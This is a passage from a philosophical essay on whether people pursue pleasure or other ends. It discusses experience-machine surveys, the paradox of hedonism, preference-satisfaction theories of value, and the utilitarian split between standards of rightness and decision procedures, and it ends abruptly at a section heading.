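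Piper's description fits Bentham and his "two sovereign masters" well, but Mill less well. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that people can desire music, health or virtue as parts of happiness, so that wanting music is one way of wanting happiness. In Piper's terms, those ends are intentionally constitutive of utility. She allows that having happiness as an ultimate end need not turn every other end into a means, but thinks the classical theory does so anyway.

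But if "happiness" is, as Mill proposes, a name for music, health, virtue and whatever else a person wants for itself, it no longer names a feeling that all of them produce. "Everyone seeks happiness" then means little more than that people seek what they seek. Moore accused Mill of confusing a means to an end with a part of it.

Piper's description also doesn't fit utility as an index of preference, since nobody pursues the index. Piper argues separately against theories that claim to cover all human action. If anything a person does counts as maximizing utility, the claim that she maximizes it is vacuous. If utility is instead a definite end that she ranks above all her others, the claim is inconsistent. To rank utility, she has to compare it with the alternatives, so she must be able to give it up, and then it can't be an end that every agent has in every action.

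The charge of emptiness is convincing, but the charge of inconsistency is narrower. Piper's argument counts against making the pursuit of utility part of what it means to act rationally. A hedonist can still say that people, as a matter of fact, always pursue pleasure, which is no more empty or contradictory than saying that people always need oxygen. Piper does not dispute the model's use in market economics, and she allows that it may have important uses for decisions such as buying insurance.

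### Desires in the background

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990) that people usually don't think about their own desires when they decide what to do. They accept that a desire helps to explain every intentional act, but say that it normally works in the background, making some features of the options matter to the agent without being one of those features itself. A woman buying ice cream, for example, thinks about whether the kiosk has pistachio and how long the queue is, not about whether buying some would satisfy her desire for ice cream.

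People do sometimes consider their own desires when deciding what to do. A smoker in a long meeting may simply want to be rid of his craving, in which case a pill that removed it would suit him as well as a cigarette. A father saving for his daughter's education is in a different position. A pill that removed his concern for her would end his desire without giving him anything he wanted. His reason for saving is that she will need the money, and she would still need it if he stopped caring. If his reason were that he wants to provide for her, it would disappear along with the desire.

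This helps to explain why the egoist's argument is so persuasive. If someone keeps asking the father why he saves, he will eventually say, "Because I want her to do well." This correctly explains his behaviour, but it is easy to mistake for a description of his goal. When he acts on his desire, he is attending to his daughter rather than to himself.

A hedonist could accept all of this and put pleasure in the background too. She could say that the father thinks only about his daughter, but that her needs matter to him because, without noticing it, he expects pleasure from meeting them. Observing how people deliberate can't rule this out. A better test would be a case in which a person must choose between the pleasure and the thing she seems to want.

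### The experience machine

Robert Nozick invented such a case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and developed it in *The Examined Life* (1989). A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. While connected, you won't remember that a machine is producing them. Everyone else can connect too, so you needn't stay out to help them. Nozick asks whether you would connect for the rest of your life.

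Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue about what makes a life good. It bears more directly on what people pursue, because someone who ultimately wants only her own pleasure ought to accept an offer to plug into it.

Most people asked about Nozick's experience machine say they would prefer reality to plugging in. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave 79 first-year students Nozick's 1974 version, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 71% of participants preferred reality.

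Some of these answers are suspect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who declined in Weijers's survey ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% gave answers that Weijers attributed to overactive imagination, such as that the machine seemed scary. A further 9% gave answers such as that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing, which is a concern about pleasure. If we exclude all these answers and assume that the groups don't overlap, about 31 people who declined and 13 who accepted remain, so 70% still chose reality.

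Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were attached to the life they already had and not to reality. In a survey published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated, and that they could now leave. In one version they would wake up as prisoners, and only 3 of 24 chose to leave. In another they would wake up as rich artists, and about half chose to leave. When he told them only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 41% chose to leave. Basil Smith's survey put more stress on having to start from scratch, and 29% chose to leave.

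Weijers then tried a version in which neither life was the familiar one. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has discovered that he has been switched back and forth between reality and the machine without noticing. About 44% recommended reality, 40 percentage points fewer than for Nozick's original. Removing irrelevant details accounted for about 16 of those points, and deciding for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12. Only the last 12 came from removing the familiar life, and the evidence for that effect is not strong. In an earlier run, 75 of 124 students told Boris to connect when he had been living both lives, compared with 45 of 93 when he had not, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

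| Version | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, tested by Weijers | 84% |
| Nozick's machine, shortened by Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Leaving a simulation to be a rich artist | 50% |
| Advising a stranger who has lived both lives | 44% |
| Leaving a simulation for an unfamiliar life | 41% |
| The same, with more stress on starting again | 29% |
| Leaving a simulation for prison | 12.5% |

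De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still holds that attachment to the status quo and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. If so, their refusals are poor evidence that they care about reality as such. But they could still be evidence that people want something besides pleasure, since someone who keeps a familiar life when she could have a more enjoyable one is not simply pursuing pleasure. Smith suggested that people want to keep their existing relationships, an idea Weijers took up in a later survey, *Experience machine experiments*. That desire would not be for pleasure either. Aversion to risk helps the hedonist more, because a person who doubts that the machine will work may be refusing for the sake of her own comfort.

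Another hedonist reply comes from Matthew Silverstein, who argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes the formation of all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Perhaps we learned to care about the truth because knowing it usually brings us pleasure. That may explain where the desire came from, but a woman who refuses the experience machine because she has learned to care about the truth is now pursuing the truth, and will give up pleasure for it.

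The hedonist could insist that an unconscious desire for pleasure is behind her choice. Unconscious motives exist, and Schwarz says in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that there is good evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives. But Piper points out that if we may invent an unconscious end whenever the conscious ones don't fit, every act will turn out to be a means to something, and the theory is empty again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism similarly warns that we can always suppose a soldier gave his life for a half-second's pleasure in his own heroism, but that this doesn't make it the more likely explanation.

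All of these surveys asked people, many of them students, about an offer nobody has ever received, so they are weak evidence of what people would do. But their results fit those of the surveys of jobs and hospital posts, in which people gave up some expected happiness for other things.

### Trying to be happy

Even a person who wants pleasure above all may get less of it by aiming at it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick called this "the fundamental paradox of Hedonism" and wrote that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim". His explanation, close to Butler's thought about food and stones, is that much of the pleasure of a game, a piece of research or helping a friend comes from being absorbed in it. A chess player who cares only about enjoying herself, and keeps checking whether she is, doesn't care enough about the game to enjoy it.

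Sidgwick did not think this makes the pursuit of pleasure hopeless. A sensible hedonist can let herself become absorbed in the game and ask only now and then whether she should take up something else. Her own pleasure is still her reason for playing, though she rarely thinks about it.

Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested the paradox in 2003. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, telling some to try to feel as happy as possible and asking some to report their happiness continuously as they listened. Both instructions left people less happy than simply listening did. This is good evidence that trying to be happy and monitoring one's happiness can each reduce it, at least for a few minutes. But few listeners find *The Rite of Spring* straightforwardly cheerful, and trying to feel happy might work better with more cheerful music.

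The same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and, afterwards, how the evening had gone. About 83% were disappointed, and those who had expected and prepared the most tended to be the most disappointed. This is much weaker evidence, because disappointment is the gap between what someone hoped for and what she got. People with high hopes will therefore tend to be more disappointed even if they enjoy the party as much as everyone else.

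Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) tried to make some women value happiness more by giving them a made-up newspaper article about its importance. Other women read an article that did not mention happiness. Each woman then watched a happy or a sad film clip. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the happy clip less, apparently because they were disappointed with their own feelings, but the article made no difference to how women felt after the sad clip. In a companion study, women who said they valued happiness highly were less happy than others if their lives were going smoothly, but not if they were under a lot of stress. The results suggest that people suffer when they think they ought to be happy and find that they aren't. Each study had fewer than a hundred participants, all of them women, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

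In 2024, Felicia Zerwas, Brett Ford and colleagues used data from 1,815 people to separate two ways of valuing happiness, aspiring to it and being concerned about it. Concerned people tend to say, for example, that they worry about their happiness even when they feel happy. They had lower well-being, which the researchers traced partly to their habit of judging their feelings during events that should have been pleasant. Aspiring to happiness was not linked to lower well-being. These are correlations, and part of the link may exist because unhappy people have more reason to worry about their happiness.

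If the result holds up, Sidgwick's paradox is milder than it sounds. A person can make happiness her goal without much harm, as long as she doesn't keep measuring how close she is to it. How she pursues it also matters. In a 2015 study of students in several countries, Ford and colleagues found that those more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, where people more often pursued happiness by spending time with friends and family or helping them.

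## Whether value lies in what is wanted or in getting it

A father who saves for his daughter's education is trying to help her, not to satisfy a desire of his own. Suppose that what is good depends on what people want, as many economists and philosophers believe. The good thing could then be either that the daughter does well or that her father gets what he wants.

Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, illustrates the choice with a rainforest that some people want to survive for its own sake, not for its timber or medicines. They get what they want if and only if the forest survives, but its survival and the fulfilment of their desire are different facts, because they might have wanted something else. On the object view, their desire makes the forest's survival good. On the satisfaction view, which some philosophers call the combo view, the good is the compound fact that people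 want the forest to survive and it does. "Satisfaction" here means that the desire is fulfilled, not that anyone feels satisfied.

On the object view, the thing a person pursues is also the thing that has value, so the roles of preference in measuring value and in guiding pursuit are closely linked. The satisfaction view separates these roles because it places value in the compound fact that a person wants something and gets it, which people seldom have in mind when they act.

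### The participant and the spectator

Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, debate which view a preference utilitarian should hold. Preference utilitarians believe that we should bring about the best outcome, and that everyone's preferences determine which outcome is best. They usually count only preferences for things wanted for their own sake, and perhaps only the informed ones. Österberg, who Rabinowicz says was the first to notice the distinction, defends the satisfaction view, that value lies in getting what is wanted. Rabinowicz defends the object view, that value lies in what is wanted, at least as the better version of preference utilitarianism.

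They connect the two views with two pictures of a moral person, the spectator and the participant. The spectator steps back from her own concerns and wishes everybody well. She hopes that people who love the rainforest get what they want, but she need not care about the forest herself. The participant instead imagines herself in other people's positions and adopts their preferences, so she comes to want the forest to survive. Rabinowicz traces the participant to David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, and the spectator to Immanuel Kant, who thought that the particular things we happen to want have no unconditional value.

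Ingmar Persson raised a problem for the idea of taking over someone else's preference. Suppose Andersson wants a certain job. If Pettersson takes over this preference, he seems to end up wanting the job for himself, and he will be disappointed when Andersson gets it. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, answers that Andersson's preference is for a state of affairs in which Andersson has the job, which rules out Pettersson's having it. If Pettersson wants the job himself, he has therefore not taken over Andersson's preference. This answer works, but it requires Pettersson to rewrite "I want the job" as "Andersson is to have the job", which is not how Andersson thinks of it.

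In a review of the dialogue, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find the step from the participant to the object view plausible, although they point out that sympathy may require only that we share other people's feelings, not that we value what they value. They see no good reason for the step from the spectator to the satisfaction view. A detached and benevolent person wants everyone's life to go well, but her detachment doesn't determine what she thinks a good life is, and she could think it consists in having certain goods. And if stepping back makes the rainforest seem worthless to her, it is unclear why it should still seem valuable that people get what they want.

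McNaughton and Garrard suggest a simpler source for the satisfaction view. Utilitarians are traditionally welfarists, meaning they think only how well lives go has value in itself. A welfarist who also thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want will reach the satisfaction view, whether she is detached or involved. This seems a better explanation than a mood, because it gives a reason for holding the view.

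Several of Rabinowicz's arguments against the satisfaction view don't depend on the two models. One concerns motives. Suppose he wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity, he knows what it will involve, and nobody else is affected. He thinks that in such a case what a moral theory counts as good in itself should match what he is trying to achieve. On the object view it does, because understanding relativity is good. On the satisfaction view the only good thing is that he gets what he wants, whatever that may be, and he may be indifferent to that.

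A second argument builds on Butler's objection to hedonism. If the satisfaction view is right, none of the things people ordinarily pursue has any value in itself. But preferences can be satisfied only if people go on pursuing these things, because people who cared only about satisfying their preferences would have none to satisfy. Rabinowicz also finds it hard to understand why getting what we want should be valuable if everything we want is worthless. He allows that getting what we want might be one good among many, since plenty of people care about getting their way for its own sake.

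The argument from motives assumes that whatever measures value should also motivate people. Österberg's side can reject this and say that the compound fact measures how well things have gone, while people still want forests and physics. The argument from Butler is then much weaker too, since a measure does not have to replace the aims it counts. The third argument is harder to answer, but a welfarist could say that she cares about these things only for the sake of the people who want them.

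### A rainforest that nobody wants

Critics of preference utilitarianism often point out how easily its values could change. If people stopped caring about wild nature, the theory would imply that wild nature no longer mattered. Rabinowicz thinks this is a good objection to the satisfaction view but not to his own, the object view. On the object view, as he understands it, we judge imagined situations by the preferences people actually have. If we want the rainforest to survive even in a world whose inhabitants don't care about it, its survival there would be good, although it would satisfy nobody in that world.

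He supports this with a comparison suggested by Krister Bykvist. A convention fixes the length we call a metre. Suppose an umbrella is one metre long. If people had chosen a longer standard, the umbrella would still have been one metre long in our sense of the word, even though they would have called it less than a metre. In the same way, our preferences fix which things are good, and those things would still be good even if people had had other preferences.

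McNaughton and Garrard reply that a theory like this is not a form of utilitarianism. It could even imply that a world containing no preferences has value. If we now prefer that the mountains remain beautiful after the last sentient creature has died, their beauty would be good at a time when there was nobody for it to be good for. On the object view, preferences determine which things are valuable but need not be among those things. McNaughton and Garrard side with Torbjörn Tännsjö, who described the view as an ordinary list of valuable things combined with a theory about where the list comes from.

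Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between a theory of what is good and a theory of what makes it good. He also welcomes some consequences of the object view. It allows that a variety of species, or a beautiful landscape in a place nobody visits, can be good without being good for anyone, as many people think. McNaughton and Garrard seem to be right that the object view is not a form of welfarism, since someone who values empty landscapes for their own sake has given up welfarism. But that is a reason to reject the view only for people who were already sure of welfarism.

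The consequences can be more troubling when the imagined world has people in it. Suppose they don't care about the rainforest and badly want to build houses from its timber. The satisfaction view implies that they should be allowed to build, but Rabinowicz's view implies that the forest must be kept if our own preference for it is strong enough. van Roojen (1996) observes that the object view can recommend "decidedly anti-utilitarian choices" of this kind, depending on what we actually want.

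Van Roojen proposes to drop the restriction to actual preferences, so that what people in each world want determines what is good in that world. In the world of house-builders, the houses would be good and the forest would not. Rabinowicz had ruled this out because a thing with intrinsic value is supposed to have the same value in all circumstances. Van Roojen thinks the difficulty disappears if we distinguish being valuable for its own sake from being valuable because of its internal nature. A forest could be valuable for its own sake, and not as a means, even if it has this value only because people want it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen later discussed this distinction at length in *A Distinction in Value* (1999).

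Sven Danielsson also asks Rabinowicz in what sense the forest's value depends on preferences if the forest would still be good whatever people wanted. Rabinowicz concedes that he has to modify his position and say that, strictly speaking, things are good relative to a set of preferences. He says we normally leave this out because we all judge from our actual preferences. This answers Danielsson, but it makes the comparison with the metre less reassuring. Someone who learns that the forest is good relative to her preferences and worthless relative to the house-builders' will want to know why hers should decide what happens in their world.

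The object view also makes it harder to add up value. On the satisfaction view, there is only one kind of good, and a utilitarian can try to total it. On the object view, a forest, a proof and a daughter's success are all good in themselves, and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, doubts that a utilitarian can total such different things.

### What is good for a person

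Many of these difficulties disappear if we ask only what is good for a particular person. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, defends the object view as an account of well-being. In his example, Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object view, meeting Shatner is good for her. On the satisfaction view, the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him is good for her.

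Van Weelden concedes that the two views may match exactly on how well off everyone is. If Evangeline meets Shatner, her life goes better by the same amount on both views. He thinks they still differ on which things are good for her and what makes them good, and that the second question matters most. To show why, he invents a theory on which something is good for a person if Shatner wants it for her. If Shatner wants everyone to have exactly what they want, this theory matches the other two on how well off everyone is, but it is still absurd because it is wrong about what makes things good for people.

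His main argument is that the satisfaction view loses what attracts people to desire theories. One attraction is the idea that we make things good for us by caring about them. Evangeline does this on the object view, because an otherwise worthless meeting becomes good for her when she wants it. On the satisfaction view, the meeting never becomes good for her. The compound of wanting the meeting and getting it is good for her, but its being good does not depend on her caring about it. Another attraction is the idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it. Yet Evangeline might be indifferent to the compound, as most people presumably are.

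If the compound is good for people whatever they think of it, then the satisfaction view belongs with theories on which certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether they want them or not. It differs from them only in recognizing a single such good. Van Weelden calls this the problem of creeping objectivism. Trying to avoid it by supposing that people also want their desires satisfied leads to a regress, because we would then have to explain why satisfying that further desire is good for them, and so on.

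Van Weelden's argument should persuade anyone who accepts a desire theory because of either attraction, but it gives other people less reason to change their minds. Someone who thinks getting what one wants is simply good for people, as a hedonist thinks pleasure is, can accept the label "objectivist" and keep the satisfaction view.

Österberg's side can appeal to a principle, often held by philosophers since G. E. Moore, that a thing's value in itself depends only on its internal features. Being wanted by Evangeline is not an internal feature of a meeting with Shatner, but it is part of the compound fact. Van Weelden replies that this principle is doubtful for well-being in particular, because whatever is good for Evangeline must have some connection with her, so it is not surprising that her attitude to it makes a difference.

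The two views are less certain to agree about levels of well-being when a desire changes before it is satisfied. In an example that Van Weelden borrows from Ben Bradley, Elon wants humans to colonize Mars, but by the time they do, he has lost interest or died. On the most natural reading of the object view, the colony is still good for Elon because he wanted it. Supporters of the satisfaction view can avoid this result by requiring that he want the colony when it exists. But some of them don't require this, and Van Weelden points out that supporters of the object view can add the same requirement. They can say that Elon's desire makes the colony good for him, so it isn't good for him once the desire is gone.

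Both sides therefore have to decide how much old desires count. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister was once strongly against selling but has recently come to mildly favour it. If old desires count in proportion to their strength, Tom should keep the house to satisfy a wish that his sister no longer has. If they count for nothing, it is hard to explain why we should respect the wishes of the dead. Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A man who wants to go swimming tomorrow usually means that he wants to go if he still feels like it. Ignoring such desires once they have gone does no harm, but the wish for a colony on Mars need not be conditional in this way.

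### Changing the desire instead of the world

People can also change desires deliberately. Suppose a woman lives in a town flat and wants above all to live by the sea. She can afford to move, but she could instead take a pill that replaces this desire with three others, each just as strong, for things she already has: living in her flat, having a bus stop outside the door, and hearing her neighbour practise the trumpet.

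| | Satisfied, of the desires she has now | Satisfied, of the desires she would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She moves to the sea | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| She takes the pill | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| She does neither | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

On the simplest satisfaction view, every match between a desire and the world is one more good thing, whether we changed the desire or the world to produce it. By this count, the pill is better by three to one, and still by two to one if we subtract one for the desire that she had and lost.

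On Rabinowicz's version of the object view, we judge the future with the pill by what the person wants now. She wants to live by the sea and has no wish to hear the trumpet, so the pill would bring her nothing of value and she should move.

But the object view doesn't always favour moving. If it agrees with the satisfaction view about how well off people are, as Van Weelden allows, then we have to count the desires she would have in each future. After the pill, the flat, the bus stop and the trumpet would be three good things in her life. Equally, a supporter of the satisfaction view could count only the desires she already has, and would then tell her to move. The recommendation depends on which desires count, much as it did for Paul, the artist who could have become a contented banker, and choosing between the two views does not settle which ones do.

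In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke examines whether a preference utilitarian has any reason to count only the desires people already have. She thinks changing desires is sometimes right. In her example, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. Later Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants to go to the sea, and they can afford only one trip. They can't both get what they want unless one of them comes to want something else.

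Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, anyone connected to the machine would passionately want it to be even. The machine would satisfy preferences better than any reform of the world could, but most people would not want to connect themselves or anyone else. Parfit gave a milder example, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug and then gives you as much as you want every morning for the rest of your life.

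One might object that people also prefer not to have their preferences changed. Zinke answers that the machine could remove this preference first, so the later changes would not go against it. Her answer assumes that a preference stops counting once it is gone. If we gave weight to old preferences, as Tom may have to do for his sister, removing this preference would frustrate it. But the machine could make up for the loss by adding enough new preferences, so the objection would only delay the result.

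Zinke suggests a rule that fits the examples: satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only if they cannot be satisfied. She doubts that preference utilitarians can justify this rule. The natural reasons for it concern people's autonomy, or their role in forming their own preferences, but under preference utilitarianism only the amount of satisfaction matters.

Rabinowicz's version of the object view supplies a reason that Zinke could not find. The woman in the flat cares about the sea, and the pill doesn't get her any closer to it. The same reasoning makes it harder to explain why Ann's parents should interest her in painting, because a new hobby won't make her a pop star. A supporter of the view would have to point to something else that Ann already wants, such as not spending her life disappointed. She probably does want that, so the explanation is plausible.

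### Causes and objects of preference

The pill came out ahead by three to one only because we assumed that each of the woman's new desires would be as strong as her old one. We can't infer this from her preferences before and after the pill, because the utility scales for the two sets of preferences are no more comparable than those of two different people. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows how economists have gone wrong by overlooking this.

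In his simplest example, a person's age affects how she weighs comfort against excitement. Let *c* be the amount of comfort in her life, *e* the amount of excitement and *t* her age. Her preferences might fit this formula:

*U*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

Comfort and excitement are objects of her preference, the things she is choosing between. Her age is a cause of her preference, and the semicolon keeps it apart from the objects. We could also multiply the whole formula by 100/*t*:

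*V*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

At any given age, this only multiplies her utilities by a positive number, so both formulas give her the same preferences. Suppose comfort stays at 100 and excitement at 10, and logarithms are to base 10.

| | At age 20 | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| *V* | 6 | 3 |

Her utility rises as she gets older under the first formula and falls under the second. Both formulas describe the same preferences equally well, so we cannot infer from either whether she would like to be older, though she may have a preference about her age.

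Broome found that Menahem Yaari, in a model of addiction published in 1978, had mistaken a stronger desire for a benefit. In a simple version of the model, the more whisky a woman drank yesterday, the more she wants whisky today compared with bread. If yesterday's whisky is *w*₁, and today's whisky and bread are *w*₂ and *b*₂, her utility today could be *w*₁*w*₂ + *b*₂. This number rises with yesterday's whisky, and Yaari took such a rise to be good for the drinker if nothing else got worse. But dividing by *w*₁ gives *w*₂ + *b*₂/*w*₁, which represents the same preferences today and falls with yesterday's whisky. Yesterday's drinking made her want whisky more, but it doesn't follow that she is glad she drank it or that it did her any good. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

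Broome's other example concerns extended preferences. These are preferences between whole ways of being someone, such as living as an academic with an academic's tastes and salary, or as a financial adviser with an adviser's tastes and salary. If everyone ranked such lives in the same order, that shared ranking might tell us which of two people was better off. Harsanyi, and others after him, thought that everyone must rank them in the same order. The argument that Broome finds in their work has three steps:

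1. If two people's preferences differ, something causes the difference.
2. We can include that cause in the description of the lives they are comparing.
3. Once we have included every such cause, nothing remains to make their preferences differ, so they have the same extended preferences.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm stated the second step this way: "Let us place this 'something' within the object of the preferences." The third step does not follow from it. Suppose the academic values knowledge because of her education, and the adviser values luxury because of hers. If we add each woman's education to the description of her life, the academic will compare a life that includes her own education with one that includes the adviser's. But her own education taught her to value knowledge, and describing it does not remove its influence on her comparison, so she may still prefer to be an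 academic.

If psychologists knew every cause of people's preferences, they could write a single function that gave anyone's extended preferences from the causes that had acted on her. This makes the argument tempting, but the function would contain a separate ranking for each set of causes. If we merged the causes with the objects of preference to get a single ranking, we would repeat the mistake about age, and two equally good versions of the function could rank the same lives in opposite orders.

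Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If he had all the adviser's characteristics, nothing of him would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. So if people always prefer what would be better for them, they must agree about which of the two lives to prefer.

Broome accepts everything up to the claim about what people prefer. One defence of that claim is that a life is better for a person because she prefers it. This can't be right for extended preferences, since an academic's preference can hardly make the adviser's life go worse for the adviser. The other defence is that well-informed, rational people prefer whatever is in fact better. That would require a fact about which life is better, and Broome doubts that there always is one. He values adding to knowledge and the adviser values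 living in style, and neither seems to be making a mistake. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, also finds Harsanyi's version problematic, but he hopes to rescue the general idea with a different account of extended preferences. Broome thinks we can often tell which of two people is better off, but only by relying on something other than preferences.

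## A standard of success that is not the agent's aim

Supporters of the satisfaction view can say that a measure of value need not be anyone's aim. Since the nineteenth century, utilitarians have given much the same answer to critics who think it absurd to expect people always to act for the general happiness.

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, accuses these critics of confusing "the rule of action with the motive of it". The rule is a test of which acts are right, and people can pass it without having it in mind. Mill thinks ninety-nine hundredths of our actions come from motives other than duty, and rightly so, as long as duty doesn't condemn them. Someone who pulls a stranger out of a river does the right thing even if he hopes to be paid for it. His motive matters when we judge him, but not when we judge whether he should have jumped in. Even people who do act from duty should mostly think about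 the few people they can help, since the good of the world consists of the good of individuals. Only people whose acts affect society at large need to think about it regularly.

Sidgwick argues more generally in *The Methods of Ethics* that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end at which people consciously aim. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence, then utilitarians should prefer those motives. So they can apply their standard to motives as well as to acts. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) points out that this is quite different from holding that a perfect person would have a single all-controlling desire to maximize utility. That desire might do badly by the utilitarian standard. Sidgwick therefore treats how to make decisions as a further question, which he takes up only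 after arguing for the standard.

*Act-utilitarianism* (Bales 1971) introduced the modern terms by separating an account of right-making characteristics from a decision-making procedure. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Bales lists the standard complaints about this theory in a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). One is that a person who stops to compare the consequences of saving a drowning man with those of not saving him has in effect chosen to let him drown. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so she must first calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales thinks such arguments fail because they concern how to use the theory in making decisions, not whether it correctly describes what makes acts right. Similarly, knowing that checkmate wins the game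 gives a chess player little help in choosing her first move.

Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly all the English will comply, so he can heat his own room to 70°F without harming the war effort, and one more person will be warm. One complaint is that if everybody reasoned like this, the fuel would run out. Bales's distinction answers that complaint, because a utilitarian can advise people not to make such decisions by calculation. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Brandt's other complaint is harder to answer. If the Frenchman has his facts right, utilitarianism implies that he acts rightly in leaving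 the burden to everyone else. Changing the decision procedure does not answer this complaint, because it is an objection to the standard itself.

### Railton's husbands

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) compares two devoted husbands to show how someone could accept a standard without aiming to meet it. When a friend admires John's care for his wife Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are specially placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. Juan, praised for his care for his wife Linda, says, "I love Linda. I even like her." When his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better if people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was in most need. He adds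 that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out.

Juan looks after Linda for her own sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives, because it concerns what Juan would do if things were otherwise. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist, someone committed to living the life that would in fact do the most good, but not to making decisions by working out what would do so. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classifies such views as "indirect utilitarianism".

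Railton uses the example of a tennis player to show how a person could come to have such motives. The player's obsession with winning is spoiling his game, so a coach tells him to think less about the result and more about the play. He gradually becomes absorbed in tennis for its own sake and wins more often. He can still admit to himself that he wants to win, and he would have abandoned the new approach if his results had got worse. During a rally he thinks about the ball, but his wish to win still governs how he trains himself to play.

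Good habits of this kind will sometimes lead to wrong acts. Suppose a lifeguard who always dives in at once does the best thing in 90 emergencies out of 100. If she stopped to think, she would avoid 8 of her 10 mistakes but arrive too late in 30 of the other 90 cases, so she would do the best thing only 68 times. She should therefore train herself to dive in at once. But Railton judges each act by its results, not by whether it comes from the best available habits, so he still says that she acts wrongly in the 10 cases where something else would have had better results.

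### Parfit on self-defeating theories

A theory might seem to defeat itself if people do better by its standard when they don't aim at meeting it. Derek Parfit examined this charge in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a distinction between formal and substantive aims. All moral theories give people the formal aim of acting morally, and all theories of rationality give them the formal aim of acting rationally. Theories differ in the substantive aims they give, which specify what people are to achieve. The self-interest theory gives each person the aim that her own life go as well as possible, while consequentialism gives everyone the aim that outcomes be as good as possible.

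In Parfit's definition, quoted by Adams (1989), a theory is indirectly self-defeating for an individual if trying to achieve the aims it gives her means that she will, on the whole, achieve them less well. This can happen simply because she is bad at it, like a man who gambles to get rich. Parfit was more interested in cases where having the motive causes the trouble, even if she succeeds in everything she tries. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who believes that her life goes better the happier she is. Her strongest desire is for her books to be good. It makes her work rewarding, and without it she would be bored. But it also makes her work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do so willingly only if she cared less about her books, and then she would be less happy overall.

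Parfit denies that Kate's case refutes the self-interest theory. According to the theory, her substantive aim is that her life go as well as possible, and always acting from self-interest is at best a means to that aim. Since always acting from self-interest would make her life worse, the theory implies that she should keep her passion for her books. It also implies that she acts irrationally on the nights when she works herself into a collapse. Parfit accepts this, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him.

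This defence seems right, but it depends on the self-interest theory including no fixed claim about motives. If the theory included the claim that a rational person is moved only by her own interests, Kate would be a counterexample.

Parfit thought that a different kind of self-defeat is a real fault in a moral theory. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, everyone's aims under the theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had. Suppose two children each face three hours of pain, and each mother can spare her own child one hour or the other's child two. Common-sense morality gives each mother the aim of helping her own child, but if both do, each child suffers for two hours. If each had helped the other's child, both children would have suffered for only one. Neither mother has miscalculated or has unfortunate motives.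 Both can fully achieve their formal aim of avoiding wrongdoing while their substantive aim, that their children fare well, is worse achieved. *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit, 1979) concludes that common-sense morality should be revised so that people do what would best achieve their substantive aims if everyone did it.

### Stocker's objection

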